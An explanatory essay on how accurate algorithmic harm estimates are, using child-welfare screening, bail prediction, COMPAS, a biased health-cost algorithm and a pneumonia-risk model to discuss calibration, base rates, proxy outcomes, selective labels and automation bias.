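# The reliability of AI harm estimates and the risk of automation bias

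## Harm estimates and the argument for using them

When someone phones the Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report suspected child neglect, a call screener checks the names against the county's records and decides whether to send an investigator to the family or close the matter. The office makes more than 80 of these decisions a day. Since 2016, screeners have been able to consult the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that uses the family's records to compute a score from 1 to 20. The higher the score, the more likely a judge is to order the child's removal from the home within two years. For some families, the screener instead sees the label "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" and a default decision on whether to investigate. Supervisors can override the default, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that they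 do so regularly. Investigators never see the score.

A harm estimate is a stated probability, number or grade of the injury, death or loss expected in a case or from an action. It comes from a decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Judges consult these systems when they set bail, police officers when they decide which victims need protection, and hospital staff when they look for patients who are about to get worse. Armed forces use them too. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists possible military uses in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from choosing whom or what to attack to deciding whom to detain and for how long.

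### From an estimate to a recommendation

A harm estimate can be a probability, such as a 12 per cent chance that a patient will die within a month. It can be an expected number, which is the average harm over many repetitions of the same action. For example, an air strike with a one in ten chance of killing 20 civilians and a nine in ten chance of killing none has an expected number of two deaths, although it will never kill exactly two people. An estimate can also be a grade, such as "low" or "high".

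The Allegheny score ranks children by their predicted probability of removal. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that each step on the scale holds five per cent of the scored records, so a child who scores 20 is in the top five per cent. The score does not give the probability itself, and a 20 does not mean twice the risk of a 10.

An estimate becomes a recommendation when it is compared with a threshold, a value at which the advice changes. If the estimate is a probability, the rule might be to investigate at 10 per cent or above. If it is an expected number of deaths, the rule might be to send any strike above a set number to a more senior officer for approval. Allegheny County applies its thresholds to grades. The default is to investigate if the score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16 in the household, and not to investigate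 if the score is 12 or less and every child is aged seven or older.

People set these thresholds and can change them. In 2019 the low-risk label required a score below 11 and no child under 12, and it covered 4 per cent of referrals. A screener would then have received no recommendation for a family with a score of 12 and children aged eight and ten, whereas under the later rule the default is not to investigate that family. The high-risk label covered 24 per cent of referrals in 2019, though scores of 18 to 20 make up only 15 per cent of the scale, presumably in part because a referral takes the highest score of any child named in it.

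Wherever the line goes, some recommendations will be wrong. A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have happened. A miss is a harm that happens without a warning. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so the right place for it depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Holding back costs *pM* on average and acting costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so acting is the better choice when

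*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing an endangered child is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold should be one in ten. (The formula assumes that acting does prevent the harm, which is a good deal to assume about an investigation.)

The proportion of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the harm occurs. A tool might flag 80 per cent of the cases that will end in harm and wrongly flag 10 per cent of those that will not. Among 10,000 cases with a base rate of 2 per cent, 200 will end in harm. The tool would flag 160 of them and miss 40, but it would also flag 980 harmless cases, so about six alarms in seven would be false. At a base rate of 20 per cent, the same tool would flag 1,600 harmful cases and 800 harmless ones, so one alarm in three would be false.

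### Learning from cases, computing from causes

Harm estimates can be made with machine learning, in which a program finds which recorded facts tend to accompany the harm in past cases and applies that pattern to new ones. For the 2019 version of the Allegheny tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues started with 82,211 records, each covering one child in one referral between 2010 and 2014. They kept the 45,801 in which the county had investigated, because the model was meant to learn what followed an investigated referral. They attached 451 variables to each record, including the allegations, the circumstances of the child's birth and the family's history with child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and mental health services. They also recorded whether the child had gone into care within two years.

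They then split the records, using about 70 per cent as training data, from which the program derives its formula. They settled on LASSO regression, which gives each variable a weight and sets that weight to zero if the variable adds too little. This left 126 variables. They held back the other 30 per cent as test data to check the formula. The check matters because any large set of records contains coincidences, and a formula that has been fitted to them will look more accurate on its training cases than on new ones.

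The split between training and test data is easy to get wrong. In the first version of the tool, the developers made sure that no child appeared in both sets, but siblings could be divided between them. Siblings share parents and much of a family history, so the model was tested partly on families already in the training data, and Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy figure they first published was too high.

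The other way is simulation, which computes consequences from a model of causes. The ICRC mentions two military examples, weapons-effects modelling and collateral damage estimation, in which armed forces predict civilian harm before a strike. In a simple version, an analyst enters the weapon, the point of impact, the nearby buildings and the number of people thought to be in each. The model gives a chance of death for each building, and the program multiplies that chance by the number of people there and adds up the results. If six people each have a 50 per cent chance of dying and 20 people each have a 5 per cent chance, the expected number of deaths is three plus one, or four.

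Machine learning needs many similar cases with known outcomes, but nobody has to understand why the pattern holds. A simulation can estimate the harm from a strike unlike any before it, provided that its causal rules are right and people are where the analyst thinks they are.

### Meehl's case for the formula

The argument for relying on such estimates predates the software. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and forms a judgment. In statistical prediction, somebody puts the facts into a formula or a table and reads off the answer. The two methods differ in how the facts are combined, not in what kind of facts they are. A nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn"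 can go into a formula just as the patient's age can. Grove and Meehl (1996) still had to make this point forty years later, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

Meehl collected every comparison of the two methods he could find. The oldest, from 1928, concerned 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as the offence, the sentence and the prisoner's age, and counted how many were favourable. Two prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the results. The psychiatrists were right in 85 and 80 per cent of their predictions of success, against 76 per cent for the count, but in only 30 and 51 per cent of their predictions of failure, against 69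 per cent. They could also call a case doubtful and leave it out, which the counting method did not allow.

Another study in the book suggests that experts can identify what matters in a case but go wrong when they combine it into a forecast. Skilled readers of social-work files rated particular features of each case from the first interview, and a crude formula combined their ratings to predict how far the client would progress. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the formula's predictions correlated with the outcome at 0.62 in the cases used to derive it and at 0.52 in 47 new ones. This drop shows why formulas need to be tested on new data. When the same readers made an overall forecast from the same interviews, they did no better than chance.

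Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better, and Grove and Meehl later attributed the exception to a statistical error. Meehl still thought it was too early to generalise broadly. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis. Little was known about how good the experts were, and some formulas had never been tested on new cases. By 1996 he was much less cautious, because 64 of the 136 studies then available favoured the formula, 64 found the two roughly equal, and 8 favoured the expert.

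Critics objected that statistics describe groups, whereas a doctor or judge has to deal with one person. Grove and Meehl answered with the example of a patient who asks how many people die of a proposed operation. They argued that a surgeon who replied that the patient is unique would be dodging the question. But they conceded that the same person belongs to many groups, each with its own rate of harm, and that it is not obvious which rate to use.

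They were less receptive to the reply that professionals can use both methods, because somebody still has to decide which to believe when the formula predicts that an applicant will do well and the committee predicts that the applicant will do badly. Yet a decision-support system does combine the two, by keeping the expert and adding the formula's answer. Most of Meehl's evidence compares the formula with an expert working alone. One of his studies tested the combination by having fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college students. Those who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula by itself, though the result was only borderline significant. The statistical table did help weak forecasters, who caught up with the good ones when they were given it.

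### The argument and its premises

The strongest argument for using harm estimates is that someone has to decide with or without them. A screener who closes a child welfare case is predicting that the child will be safe, even if no one estimates the probability. If a more accurate forecast is available, ignoring it means more missed harms, more false alarms or both, and people other than the screener bear the consequences. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who reviewed the ethics of the Allegheny tool for the county in *Ethical Analysis* (2017), concluded that not using the most accurate forecast of risk would itself be ethically troubling. The county agreed in its published response (2019). The ICRC urges caution but reports a similar argument about war. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and to weigh the available information, and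 some argue that software will help them do this by analysing more of that information faster.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The estimates are more accurate than the unaided judgement of the people who would otherwise decide.
2. The estimates stay accurate in use.
3. The estimates state their own uncertainty correctly.
4. People use the estimates well, following them where they are the better guide and setting them aside where they are not.

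The conclusion is that decisions made with the estimates cause less harm than decisions made without them. Meehl's evidence is almost entirely about the formula's accuracy, so it supports only part of that conclusion.

An estimate can change the amount of harm only if it changes someone's decision. Some of the changed decisions will be improvements, and others will be mistakes that the person would not have made without the estimate. The conclusion holds if the improvements outweigh the mistakes, and they may not if any one of the premises is false.

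Screeners who defer to a tool that is less accurate than they are will make more mistakes overall. A tool that was more accurate than screeners when its developers tested it may not remain so, because conditions change after the training data is collected. Allegheny County's records changed so much in the tool's first two years that the 2019 version no longer used any public-benefits data.

Misstated uncertainty can cause harm even when a tool ranks cases perfectly. If a tool ranks families correctly by risk but reports each probability as a third of its true value, a family with a 24 per cent chance of harm is shown as 8 per cent, falls below a 10 per cent threshold, and gets no visit. Uncertainty matters for expected numbers too, because a commander who reads "four deaths" needs to know whether the plausible range is three to five or zero to forty.

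People may rely on a tool too heavily, a tendency that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) call automation bias in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, or they may dismiss it when it is right. Suppose a screener and an accurate tool disagree about 200 families, and the tool is right about 120 of them and the screener about 80. If she always deferred to the tool, she would get 120 right. But suppose she defers in 100 badly chosen cases, 60 in which the tool is wrong and 40 in which it is right. She gets those 40 right, plus the 20 in which she correctly keeps her own judgment. Her total of 60 is lower than the 80 she would have got right without the tool.

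## How accurate predictions of harm are

The first premise requires only that the estimates be better than the judgement of whoever would otherwise decide. A tool that is wrong about a third of defendants meets that standard if the judge would be wrong about two fifths. But this comparison needs a measure of accuracy, and the obvious one, the share of forecasts that turn out right, works badly when the harm is rare.

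### Ranking, probability and rare harms

Discrimination is how well a tool ranks cases that end in harm above cases that do not. It is usually measured by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen case that ended in harm has a higher score than a randomly chosen case that did not, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two children who came to harm had scores of 18 and 9, and three who did not had scores of 12, 6 and 3. The harmed child has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

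Calibration is how closely a tool's predicted probabilities match how often harm occurs. If a tool is well calibrated, about one in ten of the cases it gives a 10 per cent chance of harm will end in harm.

A tool can be well calibrated without ranking children accurately by risk, and vice versa. If 2 per cent of the children in a county come to harm, a program that prints "2 per cent" for every child is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5, because it gives every child the same score. A program that prints "90 per cent" for every child who will come to harm and "80 per cent" for all the rest has an AUC of 1, but its probabilities are far too high. An office with fifty home visits to hand out this week could still use the second program very effectively, since it only needs to know which children to visit first. Anyone who wants to weigh the probability of harm against how serious each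 kind of error would be also needs calibrated numbers.

The tool imagined earlier, which catches 80 per cent of harms and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless cases, has an AUC of 0.85. When the harm is rarer still, even a tool that discriminates this well raises many false alarms. Suppose it screens 100,000 people at a base rate of 0.5 per cent, so 500 will be harmed. It flags 400 of these and misses 100. It also flags 9,950 of the 99,500 who will not be harmed. Of the 10,350 people it flags, about 4 per cent will be harmed. Its forecasts are right 90 per cent of the time, whereas a tool that never flagged anybody would be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

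The flag is still informative, because the risk is about 4 per cent among the people flagged and 0.1 per cent among everyone else. Whether that difference justifies acting on a flag depends on the action. If the 100,000 are children and a flag means removal from home, the county removes about 25 children who would have been safe for every one who would have been harmed. By the threshold formula given earlier, removal is justified only if leaving an endangered child at home is at least 25 times as bad as removing a safe one. If they are defendants and a flag means jail, 9,950 people who would not have done what was predicted are jailed, and perhaps lose their jobs.

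If a flag leads only to a phone call from a nurse, the same numbers look rather good: 26 calls for each person in danger. The call can also sort the people flagged. If it were as accurate as the tool and made its mistakes independently, it would narrow the 10,350 down to 1,315, of whom 320, or 24 per cent, really were in danger, at the price of another 80 misses. (Independence is a generous assumption. A nurse who reads the same records will tend to make the same mistakes.)

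The choice of threshold can also distort a comparison between a tool and a person. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared doctors' judgement with prediction rules, which are short formulas that give the probability of a disease. Where one missed more diagnoses than the other, the review concluded that they had probably used different thresholds. A doctor may miss fewer sick patients than the formula because she is more cautious and sends more healthy people for tests, not because she is better at telling who is sick.

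### Tools against people

Meehl based his 1996 conclusion on how many studies favoured each method, without measuring the size of the difference. William Grove and four colleagues measured it in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 studies. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The experts' training and experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person.

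This is good evidence that formulas seldom do worse than human judgment, but also evidence that they often do no better. The collection includes forecasts of both college grades and violence, so the average is of little use for judging how well formulas predict any particular harm.

Bail is closer to the decisions at issue here. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict, from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, who would fail to appear in court if released, which was the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Judges released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear. The researchers estimate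 that if the program had made the decisions, the city could have jailed 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates, or jailed as many people as before and had 25 per cent fewer missed dates.

Such estimates are hard to check because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The simplest assumption is that he would have behaved like released defendants with a similar record, but the judge may have jailed him for something that is not in the record, such as a threat he made in the courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem by using the fact that judges in New York receive cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because those defendants' behaviour was known. They then simulated the program jailing the riskiest of them, one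 after another, until the proportion in jail matched that of a stricter group of judges. The program's extra detentions would have prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' did.

This comparison is about as convincing as one based on old records can be, and it supports the first premise. The program ranked defendants better than working judges did, even though the judges could see and hear them. But the comparison does not measure how much injury the program would prevent, because a missed court date injures nobody and bail records have other faults as a measure of danger.

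Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported a much less flattering result in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), which examined COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to score the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving each one's age, sex, charge and criminal record. They showed 50 descriptions to each of 400 people recruited online and asked whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. Participants learned after every answer whether it was correct. The average participant was right about 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS about 65 per cent. The majority answer among the 20 people who saw each defendant was right 67 per cent of the time. The AUC was about 0.7 for both the people and the program, so given one defendant who was rearrested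 and one who was not, either would rank them in the wrong order about three times in ten.

Dressel and Farid also fitted a formula with just two variables, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It did as well as COMPAS, which they described as using up to 137 pieces of information. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority of those items concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. This corrects the description of COMPAS but doesn't change the finding that two variables matched it.

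Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom worked for the US federal courts, raised a better objection in a rejoinder. They argued that COMPAS had beaten the individual participants and that only a group of 20 had matched it. Judges set bail alone, so the comparison with individuals is more relevant. Unlike any judge, the participants were also given just a few relevant facts, clearly laid out, and told immediately after each forecast whether it was right.

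In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested how much those conditions mattered. When they repeated the original experiment, people and algorithms were again about equally accurate. On three other datasets, the algorithms were more accurate. The gap was particularly wide when participants received no feedback, and the algorithms also did better than people when both had more information. Extra information seems to help a formula more than it helps a person, which fits the old finding about interviews.

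One of their comparisons shows why the base rate matters. Without feedback, people predicted violent reoffending correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while COMPAS was right about 89 per cent of the time. But only about 11 per cent of the defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, so someone could have matched COMPAS by predicting that none of them would be. The participants mainly lacked a sense of how rare violent reoffending is, which a judge could get from one printed number without seeing individual scores.

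### Diagnosis

The gaps have been much wider in medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which language models act as a panel of doctors working through a case. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the study. The test comes from a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of interview. The doctor or the system starts with little information and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only on request. This is closer to practice than handing over the whole file, because a doctor who does not think of a disease will not order the test for it.

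MAI-DxO named the right disease in 83 per cent of these cases. Physicians did so in 22 per cent from memory and 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. The system's advantage shrinks from nearly four to one to less than two to one when physicians can use references and the cases are more typical. It is still far larger than the average margin in Grove's collection.

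It is unclear how far this supports the first premise. The cases were simulations, and the physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would bring in specialists for cases this strange. The study also did not follow any patients to see whether better diagnosis led to less harm. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The journal cases were also all chosen because the patients had very puzzling conditions, whereas most people assessed by a screening tool are healthy, and false alarms occur among those healthy people.

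In a test on real patients, AI also did better than physicians, but by a smaller margin. The test, published in *Science* in April 2026, evaluated o1, an OpenAI language model from 2024, on 76 patients at the emergency department of one leading academic hospital. At triage, the first assessment on arrival, the model identified the correct diagnosis for 67 per cent of them, compared with 55 and 50 per cent for two senior physicians. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that he welcomed the use of real data but thought the result was more nuanced than the headline. With 76 patients, the difference between the model and the better physician is about nine people. But o1 was already an old model when the study came out.

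Predicting harm also differs from diagnosing a disease. The patient already has the disease, and the right test could detect evidence of it in the body. When a screener asks whether a child will be in care in two years' time, the answer depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

### Why lives are hard to predict

Social scientists have measured how large that missing part is. The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, formerly called Fragile Families, has followed thousands of children born around 2000 in 20 large American cities. Its researchers interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, and tested the children's cognitive development. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams received the data collected up to age nine, along with some families' outcomes at age 15. They competed to predict six outcomes for the remaining families, including the child's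 school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job. Salganik and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that the best entries were not very accurate, and only slightly better than a simple benchmark model with four variables.

The score was R², which is 0 for a model that predicts the average for every child and 1 for perfect prediction. The best R² for grades was 0.19. Because R² uses squared errors, the typical error was only about a tenth smaller than if the team had ignored all 12,942 variables and predicted the average.

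Four years later some of the same researchers went to ask the families what the models had missed. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, held 114 interviews with members of 40 families, and deliberately chose many children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. They divide the error of any forecast into two parts. Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* everything recorded about the person beforehand, and *f*(*X*) the forecast. Then, on average over people,

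Among people with the same recorded characteristics *X*, the average squared error of a prediction *f*(*X*) equals the variance of the outcome *Y* plus the squared difference between *f*(*X*) and the mean of *Y*.

The first term is irreducible error. Two children with identical records can have different outcomes, but a forecaster who has only the records must make the same prediction for both. The second term is learning error, which arises because the program has not found the true average for children with that record. Better algorithms can reduce only the learning error.

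The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. Some events happened after the records ended. Bella, whom everybody remembered as happy, dropped out of high school after her father died and her mother became depressed. Charles, who attended school online, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4. He got 1.75 in the term used to test the prediction because he had moved his lessons to the basement, where he played video games. His mother stopped this and his grades recovered. Other circumstances already existed when the data were collected, but the surveys had not covered them. When Lola was small, her mother was involved in illegal activities, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. Lola's grade average was 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04.

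Recording more about each child, including their neighbours, could supply missing information, but it would also increase the error that comes from having too few similar cases to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if each of the 12,942 variables were a simple yes or no, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. The teams had 2,121 children to learn from.

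New kinds of data can still improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a 2025 study, used essays that British children born in 1958 had written at school when they were 11. From these, the models predicted the children's cognitive abilities and later education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment could. Essays contain much that questionnaires don't cover. But the study used only one cohort, at school in the 1960s, and ability and education are much steadier than sudden events such as injuries. An essay would not have predicted the death of Bella's father, for example.

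A tool with an R² near zero can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a 2025 paper on measuring accuracy, notes that R² is hard to compare across the yes-or-no outcomes in the Challenge, because their base rates ranged from 6 per cent for eviction to 23 per cent for job training. Suppose 6 per cent of families will face eviction, and a perfectly calibrated tool puts a fifth of them in a group with an 18 per cent risk and the rest in a group with a 3 per cent risk. Its R² is only about 0.06, yet the first group contains 60 per cent of the coming evictions. A city with enough money to help one family in five would have good reason to use the tool. It would still be wrong to treat any family in the higher-risk group as certain to be evicted, since 82 per cent of them will not be.

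Irreducible error is not by itself evidence against the first premise either, because it limits people as well as programs. But the limit applies to forecasts made from the same information, and a person on the spot often has different information. A caseworker could not have foreseen Charles's basement, but she might have met Lola's neighbour. Meehl gave an example in his 1954 book. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula. Meehl worried that experts see such exceptions everywhere, and the bail study suggests he was right about judges, whose private information did not make up for their mistakes.

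### Should anyone be forecasting?

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan think that comparing predictive tools with human judges is too generous to the tools. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), they consider systems, such as the Allegheny tool, that use machine learning to predict people's futures and base decisions about those people on the predictions. One of their seven objections to such systems in general is that social outcomes can't be predicted accurately, with or without machine learning. Developers justify these systems by their accuracy, so Wang and her co-authors argue that developers need a different justification if the accuracy is poor.

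A defender of the tools can argue that somebody has to decide anyway, and that the tools do quite well compared with a tired official. The improvement in accuracy is usually modest, and a formula with two variables may achieve most of it, but even a modest improvement is worth having over millions of decisions. The objection to using them is stronger where no forecast is needed. A county can offer help to every family that asks, but it cannot remove every child from home, so somebody has to judge which children are in danger.

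Since the early 2010s, Wisconsin has given its public schools a yearly score for each pupil's risk of failing to graduate. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied nearly a decade of these scores in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023) and found that they ranked pupils accurately. But the researchers could not tell whether the scores had affected graduation. They also found that the state could have directed its help just as well based on pupils' schools and districts, without scoring individual children.

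## When the recorded outcome is not the harm at stake

An accuracy figure measures how well a tool's predictions match a recorded outcome. The New York bail program predicted missed court dates, and the Allegheny tool predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal from home. Neither outcome is an injury. Some injuries to children go unreported, and judges sometimes remove children who would have been safe at home, so a tool could predict every removal correctly and still be a poor guide to which children are in danger.

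### Cost in place of illness

A proxy outcome is a recorded event that a developer uses in place of the harm itself. Nobody records every crime in a city or every illness among an insurer's customers, so developers often use arrests or medical bills instead. A proxy works badly when it tracks the harm more closely for some people than for others.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th. Without using race, the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sick people cost more.

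The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. All of these patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles to care, including transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, and distrust between Black patients and their doctors. Comparing the program's predictions with patients' bills could not have revealed that it was badly calibrated for illness.

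To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Doctors had corrected very little of this gap. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of the people enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had enrolled people with similar scores at random.

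The best remedy is to predict something closer to the harm. The researchers trained three new programs on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14 per cent of the highest-risk group when the program predicted total cost, 21 per cent when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 27 per cent when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

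A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for health, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often than they need to, the true gap in health may be larger than the measured one.

More information will not necessarily fix a bad proxy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) disputes the common view that developers should use all the data they have. Suppose that 10 per cent of the residents of two equally large neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police catch half of the offenders in one and a fifth in the other. A program given people's addresses will correctly predict arrest rates of 5 and 2 per cent. Anyone who reads these as risks of offending will think people in one neighbourhood are two and a half times as likely to offend as people in the other. A program without the addresses would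 predict 3.5 per cent for everyone, which is a worse forecast of arrest but a better guide to the relative risk of offending.

### The people whose outcomes nobody sees

Even if a court records exactly the outcome it cares about, it can do so only for the defendants its judges release, who are not a random sample. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a program learns to predict.

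Some of a tool's mistakes are much easier to find than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted a program to help with small loans. If an officer had approved a loan that the program would have refused, there was a record of whether the borrower repaid it. But if the officer had refused a loan that the program would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. The company could therefore check whether the program was right only when it was stricter than the loan officers.

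The New York bail study partly avoided this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, a method that Lakkaraju and her co-authors call contraction. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 72 miss court. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 and counts the 100 that the program rates riskiest as jailed. If 30 of those 100 missed court, 60 of the remaining 800 did. The program therefore matches the strict judge's release rate with 12 fewer missed court dates, and the analyst doesn't have to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved.

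The comparison assumes that the two judges see similar defendants, so it would fail if the court sent its most serious cases to the strict judge. It also assumes that a defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released him, which may be false if one judge explains more carefully when to come back. The method can only test a program that jails more people than the lenient judge does, because nobody knows what the 100 defendants whom that judge jailed would have done if released. The estimate that New York could jail 42 per cent fewer people depends partly on defendants like these, so it needs further assumptions.

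The records are missing the most outcomes where all the experts agree. If every doctor admits every patient with a certain symptom, the hospital has no record of what happens when such patients are sent home instead. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using the experts' shared judgement in place of the missing outcomes. This is sensible if the experts agree because they know something, but a program trained this way will also learn any mistake they all share.

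### Why asthma looked safe

Recorded outcomes can mislead even when they are complete, because they depend on the treatment people received. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate programs were neural networks, whose calculations are too complicated for a person to follow. On one group of patients they achieved an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler formula that gives each fact about a patient a weight. But a third program, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

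Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the doctors on the project thought this effective treatment probably explained the lower death rate. Another probable reason, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk Caruana gave in 2017, was that people with asthma might notice breathing trouble sooner and get help earlier. Either way, a hospital that relied on the prediction would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had made them look safe.

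The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have looked safe because they received unusually aggressive care. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, in which anyone can see the weight on asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was both readable and slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried on 14,199 of these patients. It picked up the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An expert can delete or redraw the model's term for any of these conditions, which is a useful safeguard, but only if the expert notices the problem. Deleting the asthma term also doesn't reveal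 the true risk, because the model then adds no risk for asthma, which is still wrong.

The underlying mistake is to use a prediction to answer a causal question. A patient's predicted risk of death depends on the care she will get, and it doesn't measure how much admission would reduce that risk. Statisticians define the effect of admission using potential outcomes. Each patient has one outcome if the hospital admits her and another if it sends her home, and the effect is the difference between the two. The table gives invented figures for three groups of pneumonia patients.

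| Patients | Usual care in the past | Deaths per 100 in the records | Deaths per 100 at home | Deaths per 100 in hospital | Deaths prevented by admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Hospital | 6 | 25 | 6 | 19 |
| No other illness | Home | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Advanced cancer | Hospital | 40 | 42 | 40 | 2 |

A program trained on the records would learn the third column and rank asthma patients as the safest. A hospital with few beds needs the last column, where asthma patients come first by a wide margin. Even a correct forecast of death without treatment would not be enough, because the cancer patients are in the greatest danger at home but admission does little for them.

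The rule for acting changes accordingly. Let *p*₀ be the probability of harm without the action and *p*₁ the probability with it. If the harm costs *M* and the action costs *C*, acting is worthwhile when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*M* > *C*.

If a hospital is willing to admit up to 20 patients to prevent one death, it should admit those whose risk would fall by more than 5 percentage points. In the table, that means only the patients with asthma.

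The same problem remains in the hospital program that used cost in place of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care. Measuring illness better would identify the sickest patients more reliably, but it would not test that assumption.

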